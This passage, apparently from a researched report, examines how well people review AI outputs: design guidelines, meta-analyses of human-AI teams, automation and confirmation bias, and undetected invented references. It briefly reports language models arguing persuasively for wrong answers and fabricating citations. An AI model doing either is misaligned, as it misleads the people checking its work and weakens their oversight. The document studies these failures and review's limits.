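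*Generalized eta squared* estimates the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for. Here it is the variation due to following or breaking the guideline, divided by the sum of that variation, the variation between people and the unexplained variation. A value of 0.32 means that editability accounts for about a third of the variation in how much control people expected to feel. Li and colleagues treat values below 0.02 as unsubstantiated, values of at least 0.02 as small, at least 0.13 as medium and at least 0.26 as large.

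The measure can be converted roughly into the standard-deviation units of Hedges' *g*. If the ratings of the two products have the same standard deviation, *σ*, and their averages differ by *D*, then

generalized eta squared ≈ *D*²/(*D*² + 4*σ*²)

A value of 0.20 corresponds to a gap of one standard deviation, and 0.32 to a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, ratings of feeling in control would differ by about 2 points on the seven-point scale.

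That is a big difference, but the comparison favored G9. Under the guideline, correction should be *easy*, while the experiment compared a product that allowed correction with one that didn't. Designers more often choose between easy and awkward editing, where the difference could be much smaller.

The result for trust also seems odd at first, because the two products were described as having equally error-prone AI. One participant explained that the editable product was more reliable because users could fix the software's occasional mistakes. That makes sense if users' review improves the output, which is a safer assumption for slide layouts than for a summary of a medical record.

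### Calling up, dismissing, asking and explaining

The experiments on the other four guidelines for when the AI is wrong had similar results:

| Guideline | What the product that followed it did | Share who preferred it | Some effects (generalized eta squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7. Efficient invocation | Had a button to call up layout suggestions | 97% | Control 0.21, productivity 0.23 |
| G8. Efficient dismissal | Had a button to dismiss layout suggestions | 92% | Control 0.23, productivity 0.19 |
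| G10. Scope services when in doubt | Listed possible words when unsure, instead of inserting its best guess | 94% | Control 0.20, performance 0.15, trust 0.09 |
| G11. Make clear why | Offered an explanation of the charts it recommended | 98% | Trust 0.14, reliability 0.14, performance 0.15 |

These figures can't be used to rank the guidelines. Li and colleagues rule out comparing the experiments because each one had its own description, and a different feature or wording might have produced a different number for the same guideline.

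In the G10 experiment, 31 of the 66 participants said they preferred the list because it led to fewer errors. The list probably does reduce errors, because people know which word they are trying to type. Li and colleagues, like Horvitz, weigh the drawbacks of asking against the harm of a mistake, and they note that a question might distract a driver.

For G11, participants expected to trust the product more when its description said an explanation was available, even though they never saw one. Li and colleagues warn that people may trust a system too much just because it offers an explanation, however uninformative. The effect on trust was larger when the description made the AI less accurate, which is the opposite of what calibrated trust requires, but the team considered this extra effect too small to be substantial.

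### What a description can reveal

In the G4 experiment ("Show contextually relevant information"), 39% of participants preferred the product that broke the guideline by giving standard dictionary definitions of acronyms instead of ones specific to their workplace. Some wanted to see every possible meaning and choose for themselves. Participants were therefore not simply approving of whatever sounded more advanced, and their near-unanimous support for editing, dismissing and explaining seems to reflect what people want.

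But nobody in these experiments used a product or corrected an error. The team dropped a question about ease of use after finding in pilot studies that people couldn't judge it from a description. That leaves a serious gap in the evidence for a guideline about easy correction. The AI's accuracy also made little difference to the effects of most guidelines. Li and colleagues suspect this is because reading about mistakes is less frustrating than experiencing them. If so, the method is weakest for G7 to G11, which cover what happens when the AI is wrong.

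Li and colleagues defend factorial surveys by citing earlier research in which the attitudes people expressed in them predicted behaviour. This might well hold for choosing or abandoning a product, but expecting to feel in control is no guarantee of catching errors. The researchers say that they were not asking whether the guidelines are effective, which they consider earlier work to have supported, but how each one affects preferences and perceptions. (The participants were also unusually keen on AI. Some 82% supported its development, and their attitudes were more favourable than those of the American public.)

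In the G17 experiment, one product let users mark a contact as important, so that the contact's emails would always reach the right inbox. One participant preferred the product without this setting, because they would expect that product to fail and so would watch it more closely. This is one person's prediction, and 89% of participants chose the other product. But if people do check less carefully when a control reassures them, a popular feature could lower the correction rate.

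### Differences between people

Averages can also hide people for whom a design works badly. In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) reanalysed 1,016 of the responses using participants' answers to a 36-question survey of cognitive styles. The survey covered attitudes to risk, confidence with computers, motives for using technology, ways of learning new software and ways of processing information. For each style, they split participants at the median and compared how the two halves rated each product.

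Anderson and colleagues found 112 disparities, in 15 of the 16 experiments. Following the guideline sometimes closed a gap between the halves, sometimes opened one even though both halves liked the product more, and sometimes left one in place. A gap opened in the G9 experiment, where risk-averse and risk-tolerant people both found the editable slides more useful than the uneditable ones but differed in how useful they found the editable ones. In the G11 experiment, 61% of those who did not feel in control of the product without explanations were risk-averse. Offering an explanation helped both halves, but the researchers suggest that risk-averse people may need to see what the explanation contains before they feel in control.

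Some of the 112 differences may be due to chance. Five styles, ten ratings, two products and 16 experiments allow 1,600 comparisons, of which about 80 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the total includes differences that stop being significant after a correction for multiple tests. But in 95 of the 112 cases, the lower ratings came from people who were more risk-averse, less confident with computers, more task-oriented, more methodical in learning software or more comprehensive in processing information. Chance alone seems unlikely to produce such a lopsided result, even though the ratings overlap too much to count as independent evidence.

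Anderson and colleagues warn that risk-averse users may avoid an AI feature and do the work themselves. As reviewers, such users could rely too little on AI outputs more often, but their caution might also make them better at catching errors. Ratings of fictional products can't show which effect is larger.

### Advice from Google, Apple and IBM

Apple and Google publish similar advice. Anderson and colleagues report that Austin Wright and colleagues sorted more than 200 guidelines from Apple, Google and Microsoft into categories, from the initial decision to use AI, through building and deploying the model, to the interface. Wright's team concluded that Apple and Google wrote mainly for developers, while the Microsoft team focused on users.

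The *People + AI Guidebook* (2019, updated 2021), from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, includes a chapter called *Feedback + Control*. The chapter says that user feedback can greatly improve the AI's performance and the user's experience over time. Like the argument for G15, this is an argument for better outputs in future. Google PAIR bases its advice on data and insights from "over a hundred Googlers, industry experts, and academic research", but citing these sources doesn't test what happens when designers follow the advice.

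*Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), a page on the design-principles website Design Principles FTW, reproduces a newer set of five principles. One is to provide an "appropriate level of user autonomy", taking account of the task, the user's expertise and the effort of steering the AI. PAIR reasons that people want efficiency but also prefer to control which tasks a tool carries out and how. Another principle describes feedback as a loop in which the AI learns from users and users adapt their behaviour to the AI.

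The feedback loop could reinforce the mistakes that reviewers are worst at catching if the system counts every uncorrected output as good. Suppose reviewers correct 40% of errors. The system would then record the other 60% as good outputs and could be trained on them.

In its design guidance on machine learning, Apple describes corrections as a way for people to fix mistakes that apps make. Its example is a photo app that crops a picture badly. Users can see this kind of error immediately.

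Microsoft's *Pattern 9B*, which expands on G9, advises designers to make every part of an output editable, either by treating it as the user's own content or by adding special controls for correction. Microsoft says that editing increases efficiency, can help users feel in control and saves them from settling for poor results. Li and colleagues' survey supports the point about control. It also found that people *expect* to be more productive, but the Dutch doctors who kept part of an AI draft saved no detectable time. In a related pattern, Microsoft suggests telling users that the system will also learn from their corrections.

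IBM's principles cover review most extensively. In *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) offer six principles, each with four strategies, for software that generates text, images, code, music and the like. They distinguish flaws in an output, such as bugs or false statements, from mismatches with what the user had in mind. They expect mismatches to remain even if better technology removes the flaws. Users are well placed to spot mismatches, but not necessarily flaws.

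Some of the strategies resemble G9 and G15. They advise designers to let people edit an output, regenerate it or choose among alternatives, and to collect feedback to improve the AI's training, counting edits as a sign of possible problems. Weisz and colleagues also want the AI to help with editing, but say the user should keep the authority to decide. Other strategies aim to help people notice errors. For example, a prototype for translating computer code highlights the parts the model is less confident about, so that people know where to look.

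Weisz and colleagues also recommend *friction*, meaning features that slow people down at important decisions, such as asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. They cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who reported that such measures can reduce overreliance. This recommendation is in tension with the 2019 guidelines, which recommend making it efficient to call up, dismiss and correct the AI. Judging designs by the experience people expect could also undervalue friction, because many people would presumably choose the product that doesn't slow them down. A feature that helped reviewers catch more errors could therefore do badly in a survey like Li and colleagues'.

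The IBM team modelled its validation on the 2019 study. Eighteen practitioners examined nine commercial products, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and found 286 examples of the strategies in use. Four thought the principle on trust and reliance was irrelevant to the image or music generator they examined. The examples revealed gaps in the list, so the team added three strategies, including one on joint editing. Two IBM product teams then used the principles in workshops and came up with 102 design ideas. After the final changes, the average clarity rating rose from 4.29 to 4.58 out of 5. These results are good evidence that designers understand the principles and find them useful for generating ideas, but the team did not test whether the resulting products helped users produce better work.

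### What a test of results would need

Li and colleagues give practical reasons for using surveys. Building two versions of a working AI product is expensive, and researchers can't easily predict or cause the errors they want to study. Redesigns also tend to apply many guidelines at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. The team calls for further tests with real systems.

To test G9, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same AI outputs, with known errors, in software that makes editing either easy or laborious, then count the errors fixed, the correct outputs spoiled and the minutes spent. This would take far more data than a survey. If easy editing raised the correction rate from 40% to 50%, each group would need to see about 385 errors to give the study an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, even if every error counted as an independent observation.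 With an AI that is right 95% of the time, that means about 7,700 outputs per group, whereas Li and colleagues aimed for 65 participants per experiment. Researchers could plant errors more often to save time, but people are better at finding common errors than rare ones, so both versions of the software would probably look better in the experiment than in ordinary use.

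## Do people and AI together outperform the better of the two?

On average, people working with AI do better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2024 from experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI. Results varied widely around both averages, and neither average is a direct estimate of the review gain.

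### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. To qualify, a paper had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI. The 74 papers described 106 experiments, many with several conditions or measures, which gave 370 effect sizes in total. The team's statistical model grouped effect sizes from the same experiment, because results that share participants are not independent.

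People with AI performed better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They performed worse on average than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score about 6 points more than people alone and about 2 points less than the better of the two.

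The negative result doesn't depend on any one experiment. When the team left out each effect size, experiment or paper in turn, the average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19. The positive result is slightly less certain. Small studies tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when journals favour positive results, so the true gain may be smaller than 0.64. The team did not find this pattern for synergy.

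Vaccaro and colleagues then looked for *moderators*, features of the experiments associated with larger or smaller effects. The two that mattered most for synergy were whether people or the AI did better alone, and whether the task was to decide or to create. In a decision task, participants chose among set options or gave a number. In a creation task, they produced something open-ended, such as a text. The table gives the average *g* for people with AI compared with each baseline.

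| Experiments | Effect sizes | Against people alone | Against the AI alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | +0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| People stronger alone | 121 | +0.40 | +2.20 | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.52 | +1.07 | +0.19 |

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The combination therefore wasn't just an average of the two, since an average can't beat the better one.

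The result for creation tasks is less certain. Its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the data are compatible with no synergy, although the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation often mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts an AI can fill in. For example, an artist might think of a picture and leave much of the detail to the software.

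Creation tasks may also have shown an advantage partly because people were still better than AI at them. In the table, people with AI beat the AI alone by much more than they beat people alone on these tasks, which suggests the AI was usually the weaker of the two. The team tested each moderator separately, so its tests can't separate the effect of task type from the effect of whether people or AI were better alone.

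Several heavily studied features made no detectable difference to synergy. It averaged −0.25 when the AI explained its output and −0.21 when it did not. Showing the AI's confidence or using experts instead of non-experts didn't reliably change it either.

### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues use the hotel-review and bird tasks to illustrate that it matters whether people or the AI are better at the task. People with the AI scored 69% on the hotel-review task, less than the AI alone, and 90% on the bird task, more than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it.

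The original experiment complicates this explanation. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk label 30 items each. One group worked without AI, a second saw the AI's answer, and a third saw the answer and, for ten of the items, a *behaviour description* stating how accurate the AI was on items of that type.

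The researchers simulated the AI, fixing its answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 items from two weak groups, or 22 of 30 overall. They told participants it was 90% accurate. For hotel reviews, the weak groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. For birds, they were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers.

The 69% and 90% seem to come from the third group, who had the warnings. In the hotel task, the confidence interval for that group's gain over people alone is centered on 14 points, which is the gap between 69% and the 55% that people scored alone. The bird figures match nearly as well. Participants who saw only the AI's answers were not significantly more accurate overall than people without AI in either task. So the bird result shows what people can do when told where the AI tends to fail, which ordinary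 reviewers may not know.

On woodpeckers, participants who saw only the AI's answer did worse than people with no AI, so the AI led some of them away from answers they could have reached alone. Participants who also saw the warning did about as well as people without AI.

In the hotel task, the warnings didn't significantly improve accuracy on the reviews they applied to. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But there were only two possible answers, so someone who accepted the AI's answer when there was no warning and reversed it when there was one would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, without reading any reviews. Even with the warnings, participants scored below the AI's 73%.

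The same experiment included a third task, labelling satellite images. People alone scored about 90%, far above the AI, and neither the AI's answers nor the warnings detectably changed their overall accuracy. So people's higher accuracy was not enough to produce synergy, perhaps because they had so little room to improve. But people with the AI were still much more accurate than the AI alone, which is the relevant comparison for human review.

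### The 2026 update

The new meta-analysis covers only generative AI, and AI agents did most of the work. The researchers registered their rules in advance and assembled 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. The system then followed citations to and from every paper that qualified, which brought the total to 15,495 records. One agent screened the abstracts and kept 2,403. Another read the papers, kept 420 and extracted 1,955 effect sizes. The system repeats this process on a schedule, so the estimates will change as new papers appear; these are from October 26, 2026.

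This is AI output that also needs checking. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a "sanity check" because the samples were small and they did the checking themselves. They also built an auditing agent on a model from a different company. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose data it checked. Finding no errors in 30 papers is reassuring, but that could easily happen even if one paper in twenty contained an error. The researchers also acknowledge that models from different companies may make similar mistakes.

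The results are close to those of 2024:

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 (370 effect sizes) | +0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Against the better of the two | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

The second row of the update has far fewer effect sizes because the new rules admitted papers that never tested the AI alone. Only 54 experiments tested it alone, and they may differ from the rest. When the team removed eight outlying experiments, the average moved from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained clearly negative. The confidence intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so these figures don't show that synergy has worsened.

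The update counts measures such as completion time as performance, alongside accuracy and quality. A person who checks an AI output almost always takes longer than the AI alone, so comparisons of time will tend to count against the combination, even if the output gets better.

The result again depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. People gained a lot from the AI when it was stronger, but not when they were. When people are stronger, beating people alone means beating the better of the two, so these results don't clearly repeat the clear gain that the team found for stronger people in 2024. On creation tasks, people and generative AI now performed about equally well alone. If creation tasks did well in the earlier data because people were better at them, that advantage may be disappearing.

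### Dividing the work and explaining the output

Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results for both augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and synergy (*p* = 0.031). The difference was in the same direction in the 2024 data, but those included only four such effect sizes, from three experiments. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on particular features of a patient's case, and the AI then produced the assessment. The assessment was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI classified the images it predicted it would classify better than a person, and left the rest to the person. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

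Neither arrangement is review as organisations usually practise it. The therapists contributed before the AI gave its answer, and the people classifying images never saw most of the AI's work. The gains are therefore evidence for giving people a part of the job that they do well, and much weaker evidence for having them check everything afterwards.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no detectable difference, and suggested that researchers might pay less attention to them. But in the update, AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when it explained its output (*p* = 0.002). Generative AI can explain itself in ordinary language, which may be more useful than the highlighted words or charts that earlier systems often provided. However, the team tested many moderators without correcting for the number of tests, and treats these results as hypotheses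 for future experiments.

A gain over people alone also doesn't show that explanations helped anyone spot errors. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 80%. If the person follows the AI on a random half of the cases, they will be right 70% of the time. If an explanation persuades them to follow it on a random three quarters, that rises to 75%. Augmentation, the gain over the person alone, has grown from 10 points to 15, although the person is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accepting every AI answer would still have been better, at 80%.

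### How much of this is about review?

The comparison closest to review gain is between people with AI and the AI alone. The 2024 supplement gives an average of *g* = 0.30, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.62. MIT Sloan's article about the paper, *When humans and AI work best together*, reports that the combination did not perform better than the AI alone. That is fair, because the result narrowly misses statistical significance, but the best estimate is positive. On average, people with AI probably did better than the AI alone, even though they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

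That average mixes two opposite results, so it is of little use in deciding whether to review a particular system's output. When people were better at the task than the AI, adding them improved on the AI alone by 2.20 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding them made the result worse by 0.53 standard deviations. The large gain is unsurprising, since people who are much better than an AI can ignore it, and an organisation with such people might not need the AI. The loss is more informative, because people often review AI output on tasks the AI already does well. The loss also fits the break-even arithmetic.

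The 2026 paper's text lists the same comparison as a secondary outcome but gives no estimate. The better of the two is always at least as good as the AI alone, so the combination's average against the AI alone should be about −0.35 or higher, and could be positive.

Even experiments that compare people and AI together with the better of the two may not measure how well people review AI outputs. In nearly all the earlier experiments, a person made the decision after receiving the AI's input. When there are two or three possible answers, this is more like approving or rejecting an output than checking a ten-page report, where the reviewer first has to find the mistake.

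The 2024 data include one clear case of people editing finished AI output, an experiment by Vivian Lai and colleagues on summaries of online posts. The AI's summaries scored 4.7 out of 7 for quality, and editing raised this to 5.5. People who wrote their own summaries scored 5.8. The experiment is therefore evidence that editing improves AI drafts, even though it found no synergy.

Vaccaro and colleagues also note that many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy, which can't show whether people prevented the rare errors that do the most harm.

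### Do the results apply elsewhere?

The experiments' results vary far more than chance would explain. In the 2024 data, about 98% of the variation in synergy came from something other than sampling error. The true effects had an estimated variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.1. If they followed a bell curve around the average of −0.23, roughly 42% of them would be positive, and 95% would lie between about −2.4 and +1.9. Similarly, among the 315 results for decision tasks scored by accuracy, people with AI beat the better of the two in 44% and beat the AI alone in 52%. The average therefore poorly predicts the result for any particular job, but it does undermine the assumption that adding a person is generally safe.

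Laboratory conditions may have made people look worse than they are. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the right answers in any condition, so participants usually had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

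Synergy averaged −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI explained its output, with averages of −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. This could be one reason the 2024 average showed no effect of explanations, since most participants who received them got no feedback.

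A press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where several of the researchers work, suggests that the 2024 verdict was too pessimistic, but that seems premature. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways, and the positive estimate with explanations comes from only 24 effect sizes. Many real reviewers also get little feedback. For example, a doctor who approves a slightly wrong letter may never hear about it. Experiments without feedback may therefore be fairly realistic for such reviewers, although they have years of experience with the task itself.

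Crowdworkers, such as those on Mechanical Turk, supplied 164 of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 data. Synergy was lower for them than for others (−0.29 against −0.14), but the difference was not statistically significant, and it was negligible when human-AI combinations were compared with the AI alone. In the 2026 data, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so results from crowdworkers may understate how much generative AI helps other people. This difference in augmentation doesn't show that other people working with AI would outperform the AI alone.

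The AI systems in these experiments are also out of date. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the 2024 meta-analysis shows no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022 and 2023. The yearly averages for synergy rose from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to +0.01 in 2022 and +0.11 in 2023. The update, with its mostly newer studies, found −0.35, which gives no sign that the improvement continued. The two sets of studies differ in their rules and kinds of AI, so this doesn't prove that the earlier improvement was an illusion.

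Synergy may also become harder to achieve as models improve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model did better on hard questions than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This improves on the model alone only while people know things that the model doesn't. If a person knows the answers to 10% of the questions, and the model gets 70% of those right, the strategy adds 3 percentage points. If the model gets 95% of them right, it adds half a point.

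A more capable AI may also give people false confidence. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a mathematical model by Dingwen Kong and colleagues at MIT, in which people fail to realise that an AI's output repeats what they already know. Suppose a radiologist is 80% sure of a diagnosis, and an AI gives the same one. If the AI had separate evidence of equal strength, the odds would rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and the radiologist could be about 94% sure. If the AI relied on the same features of the scan, the radiologist should still be 80% sure. Someone who mistakes the second case for the first may stop looking for an error too soon.

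## Why do reviewers miss AI errors?

Reviewers miss AI errors partly because the AI's answer changes how they judge the case, and partly because errors are rare and there is more material than they can check. Psychologists studied both problems long before language models existed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments in which people became *complacent*, monitoring an automated system too little, typically when other tasks competed for their attention. Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission). Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices.

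### Starting from the AI's answer

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which doctors use to classify breast findings and decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

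| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study, reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience. Even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could mean an unnecessary biopsy.

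These figures probably don't apply directly to hospitals. The AI was simulated, and its error rate of 30% on the last 40 mammograms was high. Invented errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have got right without one. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than proof.

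In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with a real commercial AI. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

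Eye-tracking showed that readers fixated on those images less often with the AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This drop was small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

However, readers cleared more of the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged when they used the AI (39%, versus 21% without it), so they weren't simply obeying it. Perhaps they could dismiss a marked spot with more confidence, or had become more reluctant to flag anything, which would also have lowered their sensitivity. Everyone read without AI first, so the order may have contributed too. The researchers call the work a pilot study and advise caution in interpreting it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

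### Looking for support

Checking an answer may not help if people mainly notice evidence that it is right, which is a form of *confirmation bias*. In the second of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and gave a new estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and estimated again.

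After their research, participants became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. A wrong argument can contain many true claims, so this kind of checking can make it look stronger.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly and participants about 74%, so despite all their research, participants did no better than if they had accepted every AI answer. Ten other people who did the research without seeing an AI answer averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, and the best two (90% and 88%) beat all 106 people who had the AI. The group is tiny, but its scores raise the possibility that some people would have done better without the AI's answer.

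Confirmation bias is a plausible but unproven explanation. The questions were hard for non-specialists, and people who hadn't seen an AI answer might also have found misleading material. Participants moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### When errors are rare

People searching for something often miss it when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

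*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in experts too, namely trained radiologists and American airport screeners. Both groups look for very rare targets in their work. In North America, for example, about three or four women in every 1,000 screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The images stay in view until the screener moves on, so a brief lapse of attention can't fully explain the effect.

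*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe's group later tried. Making people respond more slowly didn't help, nor did having two people search together. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but it also produced more false alarms. Rarity seems to work partly by changing how much evidence people want before they report a target. If AI review works the same way, the correction rate and the spoiling rate will tend to rise and fall together.

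Finding an object in a picture is different from finding a false sentence in a report, so Wolfe's percentages are only a rough guide to AI review. If they did apply, reviewers checking 10,000 outputs would miss 350 of the 5,000 errors made by an AI that is wrong half the time, and 30 of the 100 errors made by an AI that is wrong 1% of the time. The better AI still leaves far fewer errors in the final output, but reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If reviewers correct 70% of the errors of an AI that is 99% accurate, review lowers overall accuracy once they spoil more than about 7 in every 1,000 right outputs.

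### Why a better AI can lower the correction rate

The correction rate can fall even if the reviewer is rational. Suppose a reviewer is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, makes mistakes independently of the AI, and can't tell which of their own answers are more likely to be wrong. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the reviewer is right in about 63% of the cases where the two disagree. The reviewer should therefore overrule the AI whenever they disagree, which corrects 80% of its errors.

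Now suppose the AI is right 95% of the time. The reviewer is right in only about 17% of disagreements, so they should always defer to the AI. The correction rate drops to zero and the reviewer adds nothing, yet the final accuracy is 95% instead of 80%. Real reviewers are surer of some judgements than others, so they can still correct the errors they are sure about.

The errors that remain in a better AI may also be harder to recognise. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems, one of which it had originally answered wrong. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of the conversations about wrongly answered problems. In 40 of these, they had drawn contradictory statements from the model, pieced together the right answer from different replies, or both. In another 20, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. A model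 that made the same mistake consistently would have given them far fewer signs of the error.

### Errors that look right

Readers often use the quality of writing as a clue to the quality of thinking. This can be reasonable with people, because someone who writes clearly about surgery may well know something about it, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* cites psychological research showing that people tend to judge text as true if it is easy to process.

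The closest experimental evidence concerns persuasive argument rather than smooth wording. Recchia and colleagues describe work by Khan and colleagues (2024), in which a language model argued to a judge for an assigned answer that was right only half the time. Stronger models made better arguments for answers that were no more likely to be true, so judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate.

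Language models sometimes make errors that look right, such as citing papers that don't exist. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a study that found such references were specific to the topic, correctly formatted, plausibly dated and attributed to real researchers. A reviewer has to look them up to tell that they are fake.

### More than reviewers can check

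Looking things up takes time that reviewers may not have. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses the constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time a proper review of each one takes, and *C* is the total time reviewers have. If *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, reviewers must skip some outputs or check each one less carefully. AI can raise *V* quickly, while hiring and training reviewers is slow. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers covers the growth for only 2.6 years.

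This argument is theoretical and has no measurements of its own. It illustrates the problem with a figure from Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026). Their paper, *Phantom References*, found that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and at the security conference USENIX Security contained at least two references that were probably invented. The researchers built a program to look up every reference. They counted only works that didn't exist or had substantially wrong author lists, and ignored minor errors such as a wrong year.

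An earlier count was lower. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) cites an analysis by the company GPTZero that found invented references in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers (about 1%) that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, from 21,575 submissions. The two counts used different methods, and GPTZero's is a minimum. Each affected paper's own authors and three to five expert reviewers had missed the invented references.

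To estimate how often review removes such references, researchers need to know what was there before. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, traced 2,241 biology papers with untraceable references from the preprint stage, before journal review, to publication. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references survived. That implies a correction rate of about 15% at most, since authors may have removed some references for unrelated reasons. (Papers that journals rejected aren't in this sample, so journals may have stopped other invented references that way.)

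Most peer reviewers probably never tried to spot fake references, because checking references is not a standard part of peer review. Missing them therefore doesn't show that reviewers can't recognise them. The journal articles that Zhao and colleagues sampled have about 51 references each, so a full check at a minute per reference would take most of an hour. Russinovich and colleagues found that usually fewer than 1% of references were invented, and their program checked them at a cost of about four cents a paper.

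None of these studies varied the time available to reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* cites more direct evidence, a study by Frakes and Wasserman of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they could spend on each application. After promotion, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid on average.

### Expertise and training

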